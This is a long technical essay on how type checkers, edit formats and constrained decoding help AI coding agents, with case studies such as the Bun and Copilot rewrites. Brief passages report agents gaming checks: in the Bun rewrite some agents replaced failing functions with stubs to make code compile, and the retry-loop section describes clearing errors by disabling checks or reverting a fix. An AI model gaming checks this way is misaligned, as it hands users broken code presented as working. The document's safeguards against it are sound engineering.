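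Research systems do much the same. *SWE-Master* (2026), a project on training software agents, built a language-server tool for navigating a repository. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has six such tools, two for navigation and four for editing. Looking up a name returns its kind, its location and the first 200 characters of its definition. All these agents have to decide to use their tools, whereas Blinn and colleagues' tool supplied the types without the model having to request them.

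Hazel's repository describes it as mainly an interactive environment, with a command-line program for basic tasks. *Probes III*, a February 2026 pull request by Hazel developer disconcision (2026), proposes extending that program, mainly so that agents running in other harnesses can write Hazel code. The `hazel analyze` command prints each error with the source line and a marker under the faulty part. `hazel test` reports each test as passed, failed or indeterminate, and `hazel probe` prints the values that expressions take when the program runs. The pull request was still open in late March.

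The benefit of language servers to agents is less clear than their makers suggest. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) compared a language server with grep, a program that searches for exact text, using three Claude models. The first task was to find which file to change for each of six reported problems in a Python library. With only the language server, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens than with grep and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more, while Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, used 26% fewer. When the models could choose, they hardly ever chose the language server for this task.

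The language server did better when the task was to find every call to a given function. Xu measured precision (the share of reported calls that were real) and recall (the share of real calls that the agent reported). Opus had a precision of 0.76 with grep and 1.00 with the language server. Recall was about two-thirds with either tool, so the language server removed false reports without helping the agent find more calls. Opus also used 19% more tokens with the language server.

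How much the language server helped depended on the function's name. In a TypeScript web framework, almost all of the calls to `parseAccept` that grep reported were false, and the language server raised the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), by 0.55. The gain was zero for `decodeBase64`, a distinctive name that grep handled without error. This fits what happened with vector retrieval in 2024, when names that meant different things in different places also caused the trouble.

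Grep worked better than a language server for renaming functions across several files. Agents using grep completed every rename, compared with 67% for agents with a language server that returned only locations and 83% when it also returned the surrounding lines. One rename failed with both versions of the language server because a comment still contained the old name. That wouldn't have broken the program, so the pass rates slightly overstate grep's advantage. The language server also found only one use of a particular function until the harness opened the other files, after which it found 14.

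Xu's study had only about six tasks of each kind, and it tested lookups of definitions and references, not of the expected type of a hole. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a current model would still benefit from having the right types in its prompt at the start.

Larger context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, might also make static retrieval unnecessary. The GPT-4 version in the experiment could take in about 8,000 tokens, and current models can take in many times more. For programs as small as those in MVUBench, sending all the code worked about as well as static retrieval even in 2024, so selecting code is probably pointless there now. But real codebases can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and every token costs money. A larger window also doesn't help the model distinguish two types that share a name. Static retrieval should still be most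 useful when names collide, the model is small, or the language is as rare as Hazel. In the shop's code, an agent can probably find the definition of `Receipt` with a text search. It would do better to use the language server to find every call to `refund`, because that word also appears in comments, emails and tests.

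## Having the agent propose an edit and the type checker test it

An agent that knows the right types still has to express its change in a form that tools can apply and check. Suppose `refund` returns `Receipt(order.id, amount)`, and the programmer asks the agent to cap refunds at the amount paid. The agent has to replace the second argument, `amount`, with `smaller(amount, order.paid)`. It could replace the text, write a patch, or edit the program's syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from the text.

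### Text, patches and tree actions

To replace text, the agent gives the exact characters to find and the characters to put in their place. A patch lists the lines to delete and insert, usually with some unchanged lines around them:

```diff
 def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt =
-  Receipt(order.id, amount)
+  Receipt(order.id, smaller(amount, order.paid))
```

With a tree action, the agent points to a part of the program instead of a stretch of text, for example "in `refund`, replace the second argument of `Receipt`".

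Text edits can go wrong before the type checker runs. The old text may occur twice in the file, the agent may get a space wrong, and line numbers shift when someone inserts a line above. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) warns that malformed text edits can silently corrupt a codebase. It describes a tool that lets the agent name the part of the program to change and choose whether to insert, replace or remove code. The tool finds that part in the syntax tree, adjusts the indentation and rejects any edit that would leave invalid syntax. Existing agents can call it like any other tool, but it checks only syntax, so it would accept an invented field such as `order.total`.

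Working on the program's structure may also save many tokens. In *Beyond Text Editing* (Pulo, 2026), the agent applies a sequence of logical operations to the codebase instead of writing out every text change. In a small trial on a change that spanned several files, agents succeeded more often than with text editing and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens. The method suits such changes because a text-editing agent has to find and rewrite each place separately. For a one-line change to `refund`, the saving would probably be slight.

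People tend to find tree editors awkward, so in *Structures for Tools, Text for Users*, Beckmann, Thiede and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which the programmer types ordinary text while tools work on the tree. A tool builder can declare a constraint on the tree, and the editor checks it before applying an edit. They built this for displays such as one that shows an expression's latest value, but it could also stop an agent from changing an agreed signature.

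### Hazelnut's typed edit actions

Omar, Voysey and colleagues (2016) designed Hazelnut, the small formal language on which Hazel is based, with tree actions that respect types as well as syntax. *Hazelnut* cites a dataset of 1,460 hours of editing in the text editor Eclipse, in which 44.2% of the intermediate states had invalid syntax. An agent writes whole lines at once, so it probably passes through fewer such states, but a change to several files still leaves the program broken between edits.

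A Hazelnut program always has a cursor on one of its parts. The actions are to move the cursor, construct something at the cursor, delete what is there, or finish a hole. The table shows how a programmer builds `incr(incr(3))`, where `incr` adds one to a number. The triangles mark the cursor and ⦇⦈ is a hole.

| Program | Next action |
|---|---|
| ▷⦇⦈◁ | construct the variable `incr` |
| ▷incr◁ | construct a function call |
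| incr(▷⦇⦈◁) | construct the variable `incr` |
| incr(⦇▷incr◁⦈) | construct a function call |
| incr(⦇incr(▷⦇⦈◁)⦈) | construct the number 3 |
| incr(⦇incr(▷3◁)⦈) | move to the parent, twice |
| incr(▷⦇incr(3)⦈◁) | finish |
| incr(▷incr(3)◁) | |

In the fourth row, the outer call needs a number, but `incr` is a function. An ordinary tree editor would either produce an ill-typed program or make the programmer build the inner call before naming the function. Hazelnut puts `incr` inside a hole, which postpones the type check. The finish action removes the hole only when its contents fit the expected type, as `incr(3)` does.

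The designers proved that every action preserves an invariant, which they call sensibility. Write ê for a program with a cursor and ê° for the same program without it. As before, ⇒ means that the checker works out a type and ⇐ that it tests against a required one. If an action turns ê into ê′, then:

- if Γ ⊢ ê° ⇒ τ, then Γ ⊢ ê′° ⇒ τ′ for some type τ′
- if Γ ⊢ ê° ⇐ τ and the action works under that requirement, then Γ ⊢ ê′° ⇐ τ

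An action may change the type of an expression that stands alone, but an expression that has to fit a required type still fits it afterwards. Another theorem shows that programmers can build every well-typed expression from an empty hole using only these actions. The proof assistant Agda checked the proofs.

An agent restricted to such actions could stop at any point and leave a program that the type checker can still analyse. That program might contain holes, so an environment should submit the edit as a finished proposal only when none remain. The guarantee depends on allowing no other edits. *Toward Semantic Foundations for Program Editors* (2017) notes that adding lower-level text edits to the typed actions may break it.

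Single actions are awkward when a type itself has to change. Hazelnut lets the programmer change a type annotation only if the annotated expression still fits. But if someone adds a `reason` parameter to `refund`, every existing call lacks an argument until it is edited too. *Pantograph* (2024) addresses this with typed edits that affect several places at once. Each edit includes a "type diff", which describes how the type changes, and the editor propagates that change through the program. Where the editor can't reconcile the types, it marks the boundary of the error.

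### Several authors and their conflicts

When two people or agents edit the same code, a version control program such as Git has to merge their patches. It infers what changed by comparing the lines of the files before and after, because it has no record of the edits themselves. Adams, Griffis and colleagues, in *Grove*, list several ways this fails. If one author renames a parameter and another adds a parameter on the same line, Git reports a conflict although the edits are compatible. If two authors move the same block to different places, the merge can silently leave a copy in each.

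Grove, published in 2025, records the edits as they happen. It stores the program as a graph in which every part has a permanent identifier and an edge connects each part to its parent. All edits come down to inserting or deleting edges. An edge starts as not yet created, becomes live and may become deleted, and it can never go back. Call its current state g(e). A command that asks for state s then has this effect:

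g(e) becomes max(s, g(e)), with "not yet created" < "live" < "deleted"

The maximum of several values doesn't depend on their order, so everyone who receives the same edits, in any order, ends up with the same program. The identifiers also let a change follow code that moves. In the paper's example, Alice renames `u` to `w` inside the product `u * v` while Bob moves the product to the other side of an addition. The merged program has `w * v` in Bob's new position.

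Grove shows conflicting edits in the program itself. If two agents fill the body of `refund` differently, Grove keeps both versions there as a local conflict. If they move the same expression to two different places, Grove leaves a reference to it in each place. If one agent moves A inside B while the other moves B inside A, Grove breaks the resulting cycle with a reference. Someone can resolve any of these conflicts by ordinary editing, such as deleting the unwanted version.

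Git writes conflict markers into the file, and most parsers can't read them. Type information and other editor services may therefore stop working just when the author needs them. Grove assigns types to every state, using the unknown type where a conflict leaves the actual type undecided, so an agent could query types and errors while resolving the conflict. Adams and colleagues make no claims about how easy this is to use, and they didn't test it with agents.

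Two edits can merge without a conflict and still produce a bug. Suppose one agent subtracts a handling fee inside `refund` and another subtracts the same fee in the code that calls `refund`. The edits change different places and the types still match, but the customer is charged the fee twice.

### Constraining the model token by token

An environment can prevent the model from writing ill-typed code, instead of checking an edit after the agent writes it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, do this for a subset of TypeScript. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. If the chosen token would make a well-typed program impossible, their method sets its probability to zero and picks again without rerunning the model. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*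 (2026) points out that ordinary generation is the special case in which this check accepts every token.

A compiler can't do the checking, because it judges complete programs and nearly every step of generation produces an incomplete one. The method needs to know whether the text so far could still grow into a well-typed program. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the acceptable beginnings are

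Lᵖ = {s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L}

Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton to recognise partial code that can still be completed into a well-typed program. It reads the code one character at a time and keeps a set of states, each of which records a position in the syntax and the types known there. It keeps a state only if that state can lead to such a program, and it accepts the code as long as at least one state remains.

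Their example is a function that tests whether some text represents a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

By now the automaton has recorded that `num` is a number and that the first argument of `parseInt` must be a string. It treats five possible continuations as follows:

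| Continuation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | The call is still open |
| `ber` | reject | Nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | reject | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | reject | `parseInt` needs a string first |
| `.toString()` | accept | This turns the number into a string |

A syntax check alone would reject only the semicolon. To accept the last continuation, the automaton has to find a route from the current type to the required type in a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations. From number, the arrow `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling it leads to string. CodeLlama 34B generated `, 10)` without constraints, which doesn't compile, and `.toString()` with them.

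The search is sound, meaning that any route it reports exists. But it skips very complicated types to make sure it finishes, so it can occasionally reject code that the TypeScript compiler would accept.

The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5 families. The models wrote TypeScript functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python and repaired code that didn't compile. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short exercises. When the models wrote new functions, type constraints reduced compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8% of them.

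The number of functions that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation and 37.0% for repair. These are relative gains. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on writing HumanEval functions, while the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on repairing them. Most new functions already compiled without constraints, so there was little room to improve, whereas every repair task began with code that didn't compile. Compiling also didn't guarantee that a function was correct. Of the 26 functions from Gemma 2 27B that compiled only with constraints, 17 passed their tests.

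Because the automaton covers only part of TypeScript, the researchers used it only where a model's unconstrained answer had failed to compile. They didn't report how many failures a second unconstrained attempt would have fixed, so these numbers may slightly overstate the constraints' effect. Constrained generation took 39.1% longer on HumanEval and 52.1% longer on MBPP, though their program was an unoptimised prototype.

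Some compile errors remained because a model never finished its program. When the automaton blocked CodeLlama from using `.sort` on a number, the model wrote a long chain of `.toString()` and similar calls until it ran out of time or tokens. In another case, the automaton forced a model to add a missing return statement, and the model supplied a sensible `return 1`. The same constraint on `refund` would make a model return some Receipt, whether or not it was sensible. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) objects more generally that constraints exclude ill-typed programs without teaching the model the type system. In its example, the constraint only steers the model from one wrong program to another that is well typed.

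Adding constraints for another language takes considerable work; the TypeScript version needed 11,249 lines of Python. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a general framework for writing such constraints, including type safety for a subset of TypeScript. It can also restrict a model to programs equivalent to an existing one under given rewriting rules, which might suit an agent that has to tidy code without changing what it does.

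### Checking the finished edit and retrying

The more common approach lets the agent write whatever it likes and checks the finished edit. Here is one way to organise it:

```
check_and_retry(task, code, retries = 3):
    edit = the agent's first edit for the task
    repeat:
        if edit changes an agreed type, a test or a checker setting:
            hand the edit to a person and stop
        trial = a copy of code with edit applied
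        problems = type errors in trial
        if there are no type errors:
            problems = failed tests in trial
        if there are no problems:
            submit edit as a proposal and stop
        if retries == 0 or problems are the same as last time:
            hand task, edit and problems to a person and stop
        retries = retries - 1
        edit = the agent's revision, given problems
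```

The loop works on a copy, so a faulty edit never reaches the shared code. It runs the type checker before the tests because the checker is usually quicker. It stops for human review if the edit changes anything the agent has no authority to change. That includes the checker's settings, because an agent can clear an error by disabling the check. The loop also stops when the agent runs out of retries or gets the same errors twice in a row, since repeated errors suggest that it has misunderstood the problem. The person then sees the original task, the failed edit and the errors. Hazel's tool used the same basic loop with two rounds of correction.

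Suppose the cap on `refund` is now in place, and the shop notices that customers can still ask for a refund twice. The programmer tells the agent to limit each refund to what is left of the payment. The agent proposes:

```scala
def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt =
  val left = order.paid - alreadyRefunded(order)
  Receipt(order.id, smaller(amount, left))
```

The checker rejects this with the message "value - is not a member of Amount". Amount wraps a whole number and has no subtraction of its own. The harness returns the error and the agent changes one line:

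```scala
  val left = Amount(order.paid.cents - alreadyRefunded(order).cents)
```

This version passes. If a customer paid 5,000 cents, has already had 3,000 back and asks for another 4,000, the receipt is for 2,000.

The agent could have removed the error in other ways. It could have given Amount a subtraction operation, which is arguably tidier, but Amount is an agreed type, so the loop would have handed that edit to a person. It could also have deleted the faulty line and gone back to `smaller(amount, order.paid)`. The checker would accept that too, but it would defeat the purpose of the edit, because the customer in the example would get 4,000 and the shop would have refunded 7,000 on a payment of 5,000. A test that included an earlier refund would catch this mistake, if somebody had written one.

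### How detailed the error messages should be

Compiler writers keep error messages short because people skim long ones, but agents might benefit from more detail. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) tested this in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, using Shplait, a teaching language whose checker infers most types, much as Milner's does. Such checkers often detect a conflict far from the mistake that caused it.

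The researchers took ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines, including a shortest-path search and a small interpreter, and made six faulty versions of each. Every faulty version contained one deliberate type error and failed at least five tests. An agent then tried to repair each one with one of four kinds of feedback. Three were type error messages with increasing detail. For a function that should return a list of numbers, the shortest message gave only the conflict between "Int" and "Listof(Int)". The second added the expression where the checker detected the conflict, and the third listed the whole chain of expressions that led to it, with the location of each. For the fourth kind, the type checker was off and the agent saw only failed tests.

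The main experiment used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder 14B in the coding tool aider and had 2,400 trials, 600 for each kind of feedback. The researchers also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same programs and on versions with every name replaced by a meaningless two-letter one. The table gives the percentage of successful repairs.

| Feedback to the agent | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku, meaningless names |
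|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and one location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Types and the whole chain | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

Because of a bug, the briefest message sometimes included a location, so the measured gap between it and the next level may understate the real difference. Most compilers already report a location, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two rows. There, the longest message gained 5.0 points with Qwen, 1.5 with Haiku and 3.9 with Haiku on the renamed programs. Qwen read an average of 7,380 tokens per trial with the longest messages, only slightly more than the 7,177 it read with one location. With feedback from tests alone, it read 11,384, because the harness sent the entire log of failures.

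More detail didn't help with every program. On a program for balanced search trees, Qwen made 44 successful repairs out of 60 when it saw only the conflicting types and 29 when it saw the whole chain. The advantage of type errors over failed tests is also hard to interpret, because the two conditions differed both in the form of the feedback and in whether a type checker was running. Krishnamurthi and Flatt call the work very preliminary. They suggest that languages offer a short message for people and a detailed one for agents, which seems worth doing because the extra text adds little overhead.

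The experiment also supports a low retry limit. When Qwen succeeded, it nearly always did so on its first edit, and successful trials never averaged more than 1.3 turns. Aider stops after three retries, and between 36% and 51% of Qwen's trials reached that limit. Some of them would probably have succeeded with a few more attempts, but the money seems better spent on a person or a stronger model.

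Of Qwen's 872 repairs that type-checked, 854 (97.9%) passed all the tests. That is far better than the 17 out of 26 for Gemma's constrained functions, but the tasks were very different. Each Shplait program had been correct until the researchers inserted one mistake, so undoing that mistake made it correct again. The researchers also had to discard an early version of the study, in which some of the errors were in code that no test ran and the agent's meaningless edits there satisfied both the type checker and the tests.

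### Choosing between them

Constraining the tokens works best when a team runs its own small model to write short pieces of code in a language for which someone has already built an automaton. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services generally didn't provide when Mündler and colleagues wrote. A provider could build the constraints into its own service, as some have for the JSON data format. The benefit should be larger in strict or uncommon languages. The researchers cite tests from around the start of 2025 in which leading models failed to compile 40% to 60% of their OCaml and Haskell programs. Current models make far fewer such mistakes.

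Constraints also suit some edits better than others. In the core language the researchers built their automaton for, a model can use only names it has already declared, so it can't call a helper function it plans to write further down. A change that leaves the code ill-typed partway through, such as adding a parameter to `refund` and then updating the callers, is easier to check once it is complete.

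For most teams the check-and-retry loop is the better default. It works with any model and any language that has a type checker, handles changes across many files, and uses the real compiler instead of a partial imitation. Its main drawback is that every retry sends the conversation through the model again. A team that runs its own model can also combine the two methods by returning the compiler's errors and constraining the repair. The repair tasks used this combination, and constraints raised the number of correct results on them by 37.0%.

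## Which errors the type checker catches and which it misses

The check-and-retry loop can only send back errors that the type checker finds. In `refund`, it finds some serious mistakes and misses others that could cost the shop just as much. The function now limits each refund to what is left of the payment:

```scala
def refund(order: Order, amount: Amount): Receipt =
  val left = Amount(order.paid.cents - alreadyRefunded(order).cents)
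  Receipt(order.id, smaller(amount, left))
```

### Ten faulty versions

An agent could make any of these mistakes in `refund` or in the code around it:

| Fault | Faulty code | What the Scala compiler does |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | `order.total.cents` | Rejects it, because an Order has no `total` |
| Wrong argument | `Receipt(order, left)` | Rejects it, because a Receipt needs the order's number and not the order |
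| Missing null case | `findOrder("A17").paid`, when no such order may exist | Rejects it if `findOrder` returns `Option[Order]` |
| Unhandled variant | Separate cases for card and gift-card payments, but none for bank transfers | Warns, or rejects it if a setting turns warnings into errors |
| Mixed currencies | `smaller(amount, left)`, with a request in euros and a payment in dollars | Rejects it once each currency has its own type |
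| Double refund | `pay(receipt)` twice in a row | Accepts it |
| Swapped arguments | `transfer(customer, shop, left)`, which takes money from the customer | Accepts it, because both accounts have the same type |
| Wrong rounding rule | `order.paid.cents / 2`, which drops half cents that the shop rounds up | Accepts it |
| Slow query | `allRefunds().filter(r => r.orderId == order.id)`, which loads every refund the shop ever made | Accepts it |
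| Misread request | `smaller(amount, left)`, when the shop wanted to refuse oversized refunds | Accepts it |

The checker catches unknown names and wrong arguments in any fully typed code. It may or may not catch a missing order, an unhandled kind of payment or a mix of currencies, depending on how people wrote the types. If `findOrder` returned a plain Order, or null when it found nothing, Scala would accept the code by default, and the program would fail when a customer entered a wrong order number. If all currencies shared the single type Amount, Scala would treat 50 euros and 50 dollars as the same sum.

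The PyCon DE talk *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, by a developer of the Python type checker Pyrefly, gives two examples of agent errors that type checkers catch. In one, an agent adds an argument to a function and reports that it has updated all 47 calls, but it has missed one. In the other, a function is declared to return a user, but the database lookup inside it may return nothing. The checker reports the mistake in that function, so the agent can fix it there without searching through all the code that uses the result.

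### Counting what a type allows

We can measure how much a type leaves open by counting the functions that fit it. The count includes only total functions, which return a result for every input and never crash, run forever or have side effects. If the input type has m values and the output type has n, there are nᵐ total functions, because each of the m inputs can have any of the n results.

| Type | Number of total functions | What they are |
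|---|---|---|
| ∀a. a → a | 1 | Return the input |
| Bool → Bool | 2² = 4 | Return the input, return its opposite, always true, always false |
| (Bool, Bool) → Bool | 2⁴ = 16 | "And", "or", "equal" and 13 others |

A function of type ∀a. a → a must work for every type a, including types unknown to its author, so it can't create a value of type a or look inside one. It can only return the value it received. A type can therefore completely determine what a function does without stating it.

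The type of `refund` is at the other extreme. A Scala Int has 2³² possible values. For a single order, even if the receipt always carries the right order number, the function can respond to each of the 2³² possible requests with any of 2³² amounts. That makes (2³²)^(2³²) possible functions, a number with about 41 billion digits. The type checker accepts all of them, including those that refund the wrong amount.

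Richer types reduce the number of different functions an agent could write that pass the type checker. Suppose a shop has a function that decides whether a reason for a return is acceptable. If the reason is text, there is no practical limit to the functions the agent could write. If the reason is one of the three variants Damaged, Late and Unwanted, and the answer is yes or no, only 2³ = 8 functions are possible. Three tests, one for each reason, are enough to tell them apart.

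Types with variables, like a in the table, can narrow the choice too. The shop could let the receipt carry an order number of any type and move the last line of `refund` into a helper:

```scala
case class Receipt[I](orderId: I, refunded: Amount)
def makeReceipt[I](id: I, amount: Amount): Receipt[I] = Receipt(id, amount)
```

A total function of this type can't create an order number, so it has to copy the one it received. An agent could still get the amount wrong.

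Some of the accepted faults become type errors in the same way. If the shop's account and the customer's account have different types, the compiler rejects a transfer with the two swapped. Rust, a language with stricter rules about memory, could also catch one form of double refund. A Rust function can take ownership of a value, after which the caller can't use it again. If `pay` takes ownership of the receipt, a second `pay(receipt)` doesn't compile. Ownership wouldn't stop an agent from creating two receipts for the same return, though. With refinement types, a programmer can also specify that a refund never exceeds the payment, but writing the rule takes more work.

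The counts are slightly idealised. Scala functions can throw errors, loop forever or return null, so a Scala function of type ∀a. a → a doesn't have to return its input. Two programs also count as the same function if they always give the same results, so no type in the table could rule out the slow query, which returns the same results as a fast one.

### Why no checker is exact

It would be convenient to have a checker that accepts a program exactly when the program never commits a type error. No such checker can exist for an ordinary programming language. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish. An exact type checker would be such a procedure. To find out whether some program finishes, one could put it in front of a deliberate type error:

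```
run the program
subtract the text "cents" from 5
```

This code commits a type error exactly when the program finishes. No checker can determine whether that will happen for every program, because doing so would solve Turing's halting problem. The same limit applies to any other question about what programs do when they run, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for every program.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject some harmless programs or accept some faulty ones. Scala's checker rejects this line, although the text after `else` never comes into play:

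```scala
val limit: Amount = if 2 + 2 == 4 then order.paid else "none"
```

The checker requires both branches to be Amounts without working out the condition, which is simple and safe. TypeScript more often errs in the other direction, accepting code that can fail. By default, it treats the first item of a list of refunds as a refund even when the list is empty, so the program can fail when it uses that item. Its designers accepted such gaps because programmers would find the stricter rule tiresome.

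An agent must do at least one more round of edits each time the type checker wrongly rejects a program. Stricter languages probably require more of these rounds, but they catch more real faults.

Even if a language's rules are sound, its compiler and libraries have to implement them correctly. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reports memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some of these bugs let code that uses none of Rust's unsafe features trigger undefined behaviour, where the language doesn't define what the program will do. Rust's checks are meant to prevent this.

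The compiler accepts the wrong rounding rule because nobody has specified which rule the shop uses. Turing's result isn't the reason, since a check for rounding would be easy to build. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, writes in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) that type systems can show the absence of bugs, "but not the presence of correctness". He modelled the sentence on Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

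### Which errors compilers find in agents' code

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agents gives a large sample of what a strict compiler catches. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how the team moved more than 800,000 lines from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The team split the work into 128 pull requests, used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026) gives a first-hand account in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, and writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

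*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a typed language for agent systems, cites Toub for the finding that 84% of 8,678 compiler errors were mechanical violations involving names, types and traits. A trait is a set of operations that a Rust type must provide before certain code can use it. About 7,300 of the errors were therefore much like `order.total` or a String in place of an Order.

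Figures like this are easy to misread because they don't measure the share of all mistakes that a type checker catches. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* cites a 2025 academic study in which 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type-check failures, then asks readers to imagine their projects if "94% of your failures went away". The study counted only code that didn't compile, so the 94%, like the 84%, excludes mistakes such as a wrong rounding rule, which don't cause compiler errors.

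Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, cover a little more ground, because they also counted programs that compiled and then failed while running. Seven models wrote solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in four languages. The researchers collected the 86,726 solutions that failed in one of these two ways:

| Language | Did not compile | Compiled, then failed while running |
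|---|---|---|
| C++ | 9,953 | 5,605 |
| Java | 6,996 | 8,279 |
| C | 12,304 | 9,135 |
| Rust | 23,416 | 11,038 |

Rust's strict checks rejected the most programs. With the basic prompt, 43.4% of the Rust compile errors were mismatched types, 20.5% were missing imports and 16.7% were violations of the rules on ownership and lifetimes (how long a value stays usable). Yet Rust also had the most failures at run time. The models may have been worse at writing Rust, and Rust stops with an error in some situations where C carries on with a wrong value, so this result doesn't show that the checks did harm.

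Access to a compiler helps a model repair the errors that compilers report. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), compiler access reduced erroneous solutions from 948 to 334. References to things that didn't exist fell by 86.8% and syntax errors by 75.5%.

But a program that compiles after a repair may still be wrong. When Nogueira and colleagues returned the error to the models, they turned only 7.8% of the solutions with mismatched types into programs that passed every test. For missing imports and several other errors that need only a small local change, the share was between 12.4% and 15.4%. Krishnamurthi and Flatt's agents did far better, but each of their programs contained only one mistake. A new program can contain both a type error and a misunderstanding of the problem, and correcting the type error doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

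Most of the models in this study were small or old. The strongest, an open model called GPT-oss:120b, made 102 compile errors in C++ with the basic prompt, while the others made between 347 and 2,486. Current agents make even fewer errors per line but write far more lines.

### What stays wrong in code that compiles

The most detailed record of such errors comes from the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at a time. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

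Bun was rewritten in Rust because of Rust's types. Many of Bun's earlier bugs came from using memory after it had been released, or from releasing it twice, and the Rust compiler rejects such mistakes unless they are in code marked unsafe. The agents weren't allowed to run the compiler while they translated the files. When Sumner's workflow ran it on the reorganised code, it reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents then worked through as a list of tasks.

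When asked to make the code compile, some agents at first replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right signature but don't do the work. A stub for `refund` could return the same Receipt for every order, and the type checker would accept it. Sumner changed the instructions so that the reviewing agents would reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

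The reviewing agents also found errors in code that compiled. Each agent saw only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a C library that would free it later, then freed the block immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. Rust's ownership rules normally prevent this, but they don't cover what a C library does with a pointer.

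After all this, Bun's entire test suite passed on six platforms. On one of them it had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has since fixed them all. Sumner explains four:

- In Zig, the code inside a certain kind of check always runs. The Rust version of the check disappears from the finished product, along with everything inside it. One such check contained a call that registered a file for live updates, so live updates broke in the released program although they worked in the developers' builds.
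- An agent used the number 64 as a placeholder for a block size and nobody replaced it. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded.
- Some text data had an odd number of bytes where the format uses pairs. The Zig code ignored the extra byte, but the Rust function stopped the program.
- A function that adds colours to text began to process package names as well, and printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt".

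The placeholder is the same kind of mistake as the shop's rounding rule. The type requires a whole number, and 64 is one. In the other three cases, the Rust code looked like the Zig code and had correct types, but it did something different. Nineteen regressions is very few for a million-line change, though the agents had the old program and its tests to work from.

Other evidence suggests that errors of meaning are the main remaining problem. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that logic and semantic bugs, where a program computes something other than what its author intended, were among the kinds researchers reported most often. Nogueira and colleagues found a more basic weakness: their models often left out simple checks on input. In the shop's code, an example would be a `refund` that accepts a negative amount. `smaller(amount, left)` lets −500 through because it is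 smaller than whatever is left of the payment, and none of the types forbid negative amounts.

### Whether a type checker helps agents succeed

Counting errors doesn't show whether agents complete more tasks when they have a type checker. Pyrefly's *Talk*, presented at a Python conference in 2026, describes how the tool's team at Meta tested this directly. They gave agents the same tasks with and without a type checker and used tests to judge the results.

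Python is a useful language for this experiment because its types are optional, so codebases differ in how much of the code has them. The team used two sets of tasks:

| | Meta's internal tasks | SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code with types | Generally high | Generally low |
| Type checker | Pyre, Meta's older checker | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
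| Effect on success | From about 80% to 84% | No meaningful change |

Agents also took fewer steps, explored less and generally finished sooner in the well-typed code. In the poorly typed code, errors distracted them from the task, and they fixed imports, missing attributes and mismatched signatures in neighbouring code instead. For example, an agent that had to change a Python version of `refund` might spend its time tidying the old invoice code next to it.

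The gain of about four points means the checker prevented roughly a fifth of the failures. This fits the table of faulty refunds, where types miss half of the mistakes. The experiment doesn't prove that good type coverage caused the gain, because the checker and the models also differed between the two sets of tasks. Pyrefly's developers say the most direct test would be to repeat the experiment on well-typed open-source projects. They also suspect that tasks more closely related to types would show a larger effect.

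How the agent received the errors mattered at least as much as their content. It worked best to check after every edit and send the results in a separate message. Even a report of zero errors helped, because it kept agents from going back over work they had already verified. When the only check came at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. Claude tended to fix every error it saw, relevant or not, while GPT often ignored errors until the team's program forced it to deal with them.

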